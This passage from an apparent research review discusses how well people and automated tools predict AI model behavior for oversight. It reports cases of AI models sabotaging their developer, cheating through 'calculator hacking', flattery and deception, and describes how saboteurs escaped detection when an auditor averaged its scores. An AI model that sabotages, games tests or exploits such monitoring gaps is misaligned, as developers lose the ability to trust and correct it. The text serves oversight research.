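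The researcher classified all five models correctly, which someone flipping a coin for each would do once in 32 tries. The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had flagged the sabotage in nearly all of the individual transcripts, but the evidence got lost when it combined thousands of them. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts that scored highest on measures such as bizarre behavior.

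This is a good example of someone noticing which results are odd. But it involved one person and one round, and the saboteurs did little to hide. Treutlein and colleagues also point out that the harmless models in the game misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. The average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs without a person's help if the harmless models had behaved better. A program that reports the worst transcripts instead of averages might also have caught them. The researcher's skill came from doing audits, so the result doesn't show that practice at prediction would produce that skill.

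### Predicting what the next model can do

Forecasting what future models will be able to do is a separate skill from predicting how a particular model will respond. Forecasting matters for oversight because people are unlikely to test for an ability they think a model lacks.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

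The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems that its AI agents had found. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

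Forecasts over shorter periods look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The clear errors were again underestimates. The forecast for a test of simple computer tasks was 60%, but the actual score was 72.6%, and the forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low.

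Feedback may help here too. Todd attributes the early errors partly to doubting that a recent speed-up would last, and reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting this at the end of 2025. That is one person's account, based on only a few forecasts.

AI forecasters have nearly caught up with professionals on general forecasting questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. But the result doesn't show that AI forecasters can predict how a particular model will behave.

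### How well do models predict other models?

One way to automate prediction is to train a separate model on another model's behavior. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained forecasters to read a single reasoning text and its answer. The forecasters then predicted how likely the model was to give the same answer if it ran again, and how much each part of the question had affected the answer.

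To create the training data, the researchers ran the model ten times on each question and, for the second task, ten more times with each part of the question removed. Each forecaster started as a copy of the model it had to predict. The table shows how well predictions about one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, matched its behavior. A score of 1 means the predictions put every case in the right order, and 0 means they were no use.

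| Predictor | Will it repeat its answer? | Which parts of the question mattered? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, untrained | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 0.224 | 0.417 |

The forecaster beat much larger models while using less than a ten-thousandth of their computation. Levy and colleagues call both the larger models and people "naive readers", because they understand the language but haven't learned how the model they are reading about tends to behave. In principle a person could learn this too, but would have to learn it from far fewer examples.

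Some results suggest that a reader may learn little from the reasoning text itself. For another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, removing that text barely affected predictions about which parts of the question mattered (0.723 with the text and 0.714 without), but it made a large difference to predictions about repeated answers (0.568 with the text and 0.316 without).

The forecasters didn't generalize well to new material. One trained on factual claims and math problems made useless predictions about repeated answers when tested on logic puzzles (0.005), though it reached 0.438 after brief training on the puzzles. Levy and colleagues haven't shown that the method works on very different tasks, and each new task requires many more runs of the model.

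Another approach is to observe similar models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared ways of predicting a model's behavior on nine tests, including tests of flattery and cheating. Models' self-reports barely correlated with their behavior, averaging 0.04. Predictions by another language model acting as an analyst had a correlation of 0.30. Using the average behavior of other models, with no information about the model in question, gave a correlation of 0.53.

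This is somewhat encouraging for human intuition, since a person who has worked with many models may have learned a rough version of that average. But the average can't show what is peculiar to one model, such as a disposition to sabotage its developer. It gives an overseer an idea of what is normal, which they need to notice anything abnormal.

Predicting the effects of further training is harder. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more broadly, though unevenly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before training partly predicted how badly it would behave on particular questions afterwards. A person can't see those activations by talking to the model.

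*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 forecast how training a model to have one trait would affect its other traits. The forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the results. The correlation was almost as high, at 0.32, when Claude had to assume that traits go together in models as they do in people. Results from training other models predicted the effects better than any of Claude's forecasts did.

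A model's behavior may also be predictable before it starts to answer. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) forecasts the activations a model will have during its answer, and these forecasts contain some information about whether the answer will be deceptive.

### Forecasting misbehavior before release

The most realistic test so far predicts behavior by running the new model itself. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

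1. The researchers take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off before a reply.
2. The new model writes the missing reply.
3. Another model counts how often the replies contain each kind of misbehavior. These rates are the forecast.
4. After release, the researchers measure the same rates in real conversations with the new model.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers committed to forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the results. They also applied the method to earlier releases. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. An older method, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, covered some of the same kinds of misbehavior. On those, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older method.

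A simple baseline, which assumed no change from the previous model, was much harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts beat it on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior and were no better on average. Many of the rates had hardly changed, so the baseline was often nearly right.

The largest error concerned a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues think this happened mainly because the simulated tools differed from the real ones, a difference they may be able to fix. But a developer who relied on this forecast would have greatly underestimated a behavior it already knew to look for.

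### Who checks the predictors?

The best way to check a prediction is to compare it with what actually happens. Levy and colleagues could run a model again and see whether it repeated its answer, and Williams and colleagues could compare their forecasts with what happened after release. Checking after release is too late to prevent harm from that release, but it shows how far to trust the method next time.

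Part of the check still depends on other models. At OpenAI, a language model counted the misbehavior both before and after release. If that model can't recognize some kind of misbehavior, both counts will be too low and the forecast will look accurate. A different language model may fail to recognize the same kind.

People can easily read the replies that the counting model flagged and see whether it was right. But the rarity of misbehavior again makes it much harder to find the cases the model missed. Even at the real rate of calculator hacking, a person who read 1,000 random replies would have about a 70% chance of seeing no cases.

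Outsiders have less data than the company, but Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on public collections of conversations were still informative, though weaker. Independent groups could therefore do some of this checking if they had access to the new model.

### Should people leave prediction to machines?

Some argue that people should automate prediction because human intuition can't keep up. Levy and colleagues argue that decisions about whether to trust an answer have to be made at a scale where even running the model several times is too expensive. Anthropic similarly argues for automating audits because faster development will mean more models to audit and more to check in each one. The number of false alarms also supports automation, since nobody can review 10,000 flags by hand for every 90 harmful actions.

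The strongest reason for doubt is that a trained forecaster predicts only what it was trained to predict. One trained to estimate how often a model will repeat an answer won't reveal that the model has begun to coordinate with other copies of itself. Automated audits can search for new problems, and Williams and colleagues found that theirs would have caught calculator hacking before the release of the first model that did it. But someone still has to decide where to search. In *AuditBench*, one automated tool did poorly partly because its standard instructions focused on a narrow range of scenarios.

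The other position is that people don't need to predict every output. A doctor can't predict every symptom, but knows which test to order and which result looks wrong. On this view, an overseer needs a mental model good enough to suspect the right things, and can leave the counting to machines. The audit of the three saboteurs fits this view well, since the researcher read only a small share of the transcripts and still found what was missing from the summaries.

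This position also has a weakness, because people can notice that a result is odd only if they know what is normal for a model. They tend to expect models to find the same things hard that people do, so they may investigate harmless quirks and overlook dangerous behavior that looks ordinary. More experience might correct this, but experienced researchers have also been wrong about how fast models would improve and which research ideas would work better.

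The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because both require machines to handle the volume. The open question is whether a person with trained intuition adds anything to a good automated audit, and the answer could change as automated auditors improve.

An experiment could measure this with the models from *AuditBench*. An auditor can play each auditing game only once, but the models have 14 different hidden behaviors, so people could practice on some and be tested on others. One group would practice predicting the models' replies, with feedback. A second group would spend the same time reading the replies without predicting them. Both groups would then audit new models with help from the same AI agent, and the agent would also audit those models alone.

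If the untrained group found the hidden behavior 35% of the time and the trained group 50%, the researchers would need about 170 audits per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two hours each, that is about 340 hours per group. They should also include models with nothing wrong, to see whether practice reduces false alarms or only makes people more suspicious.
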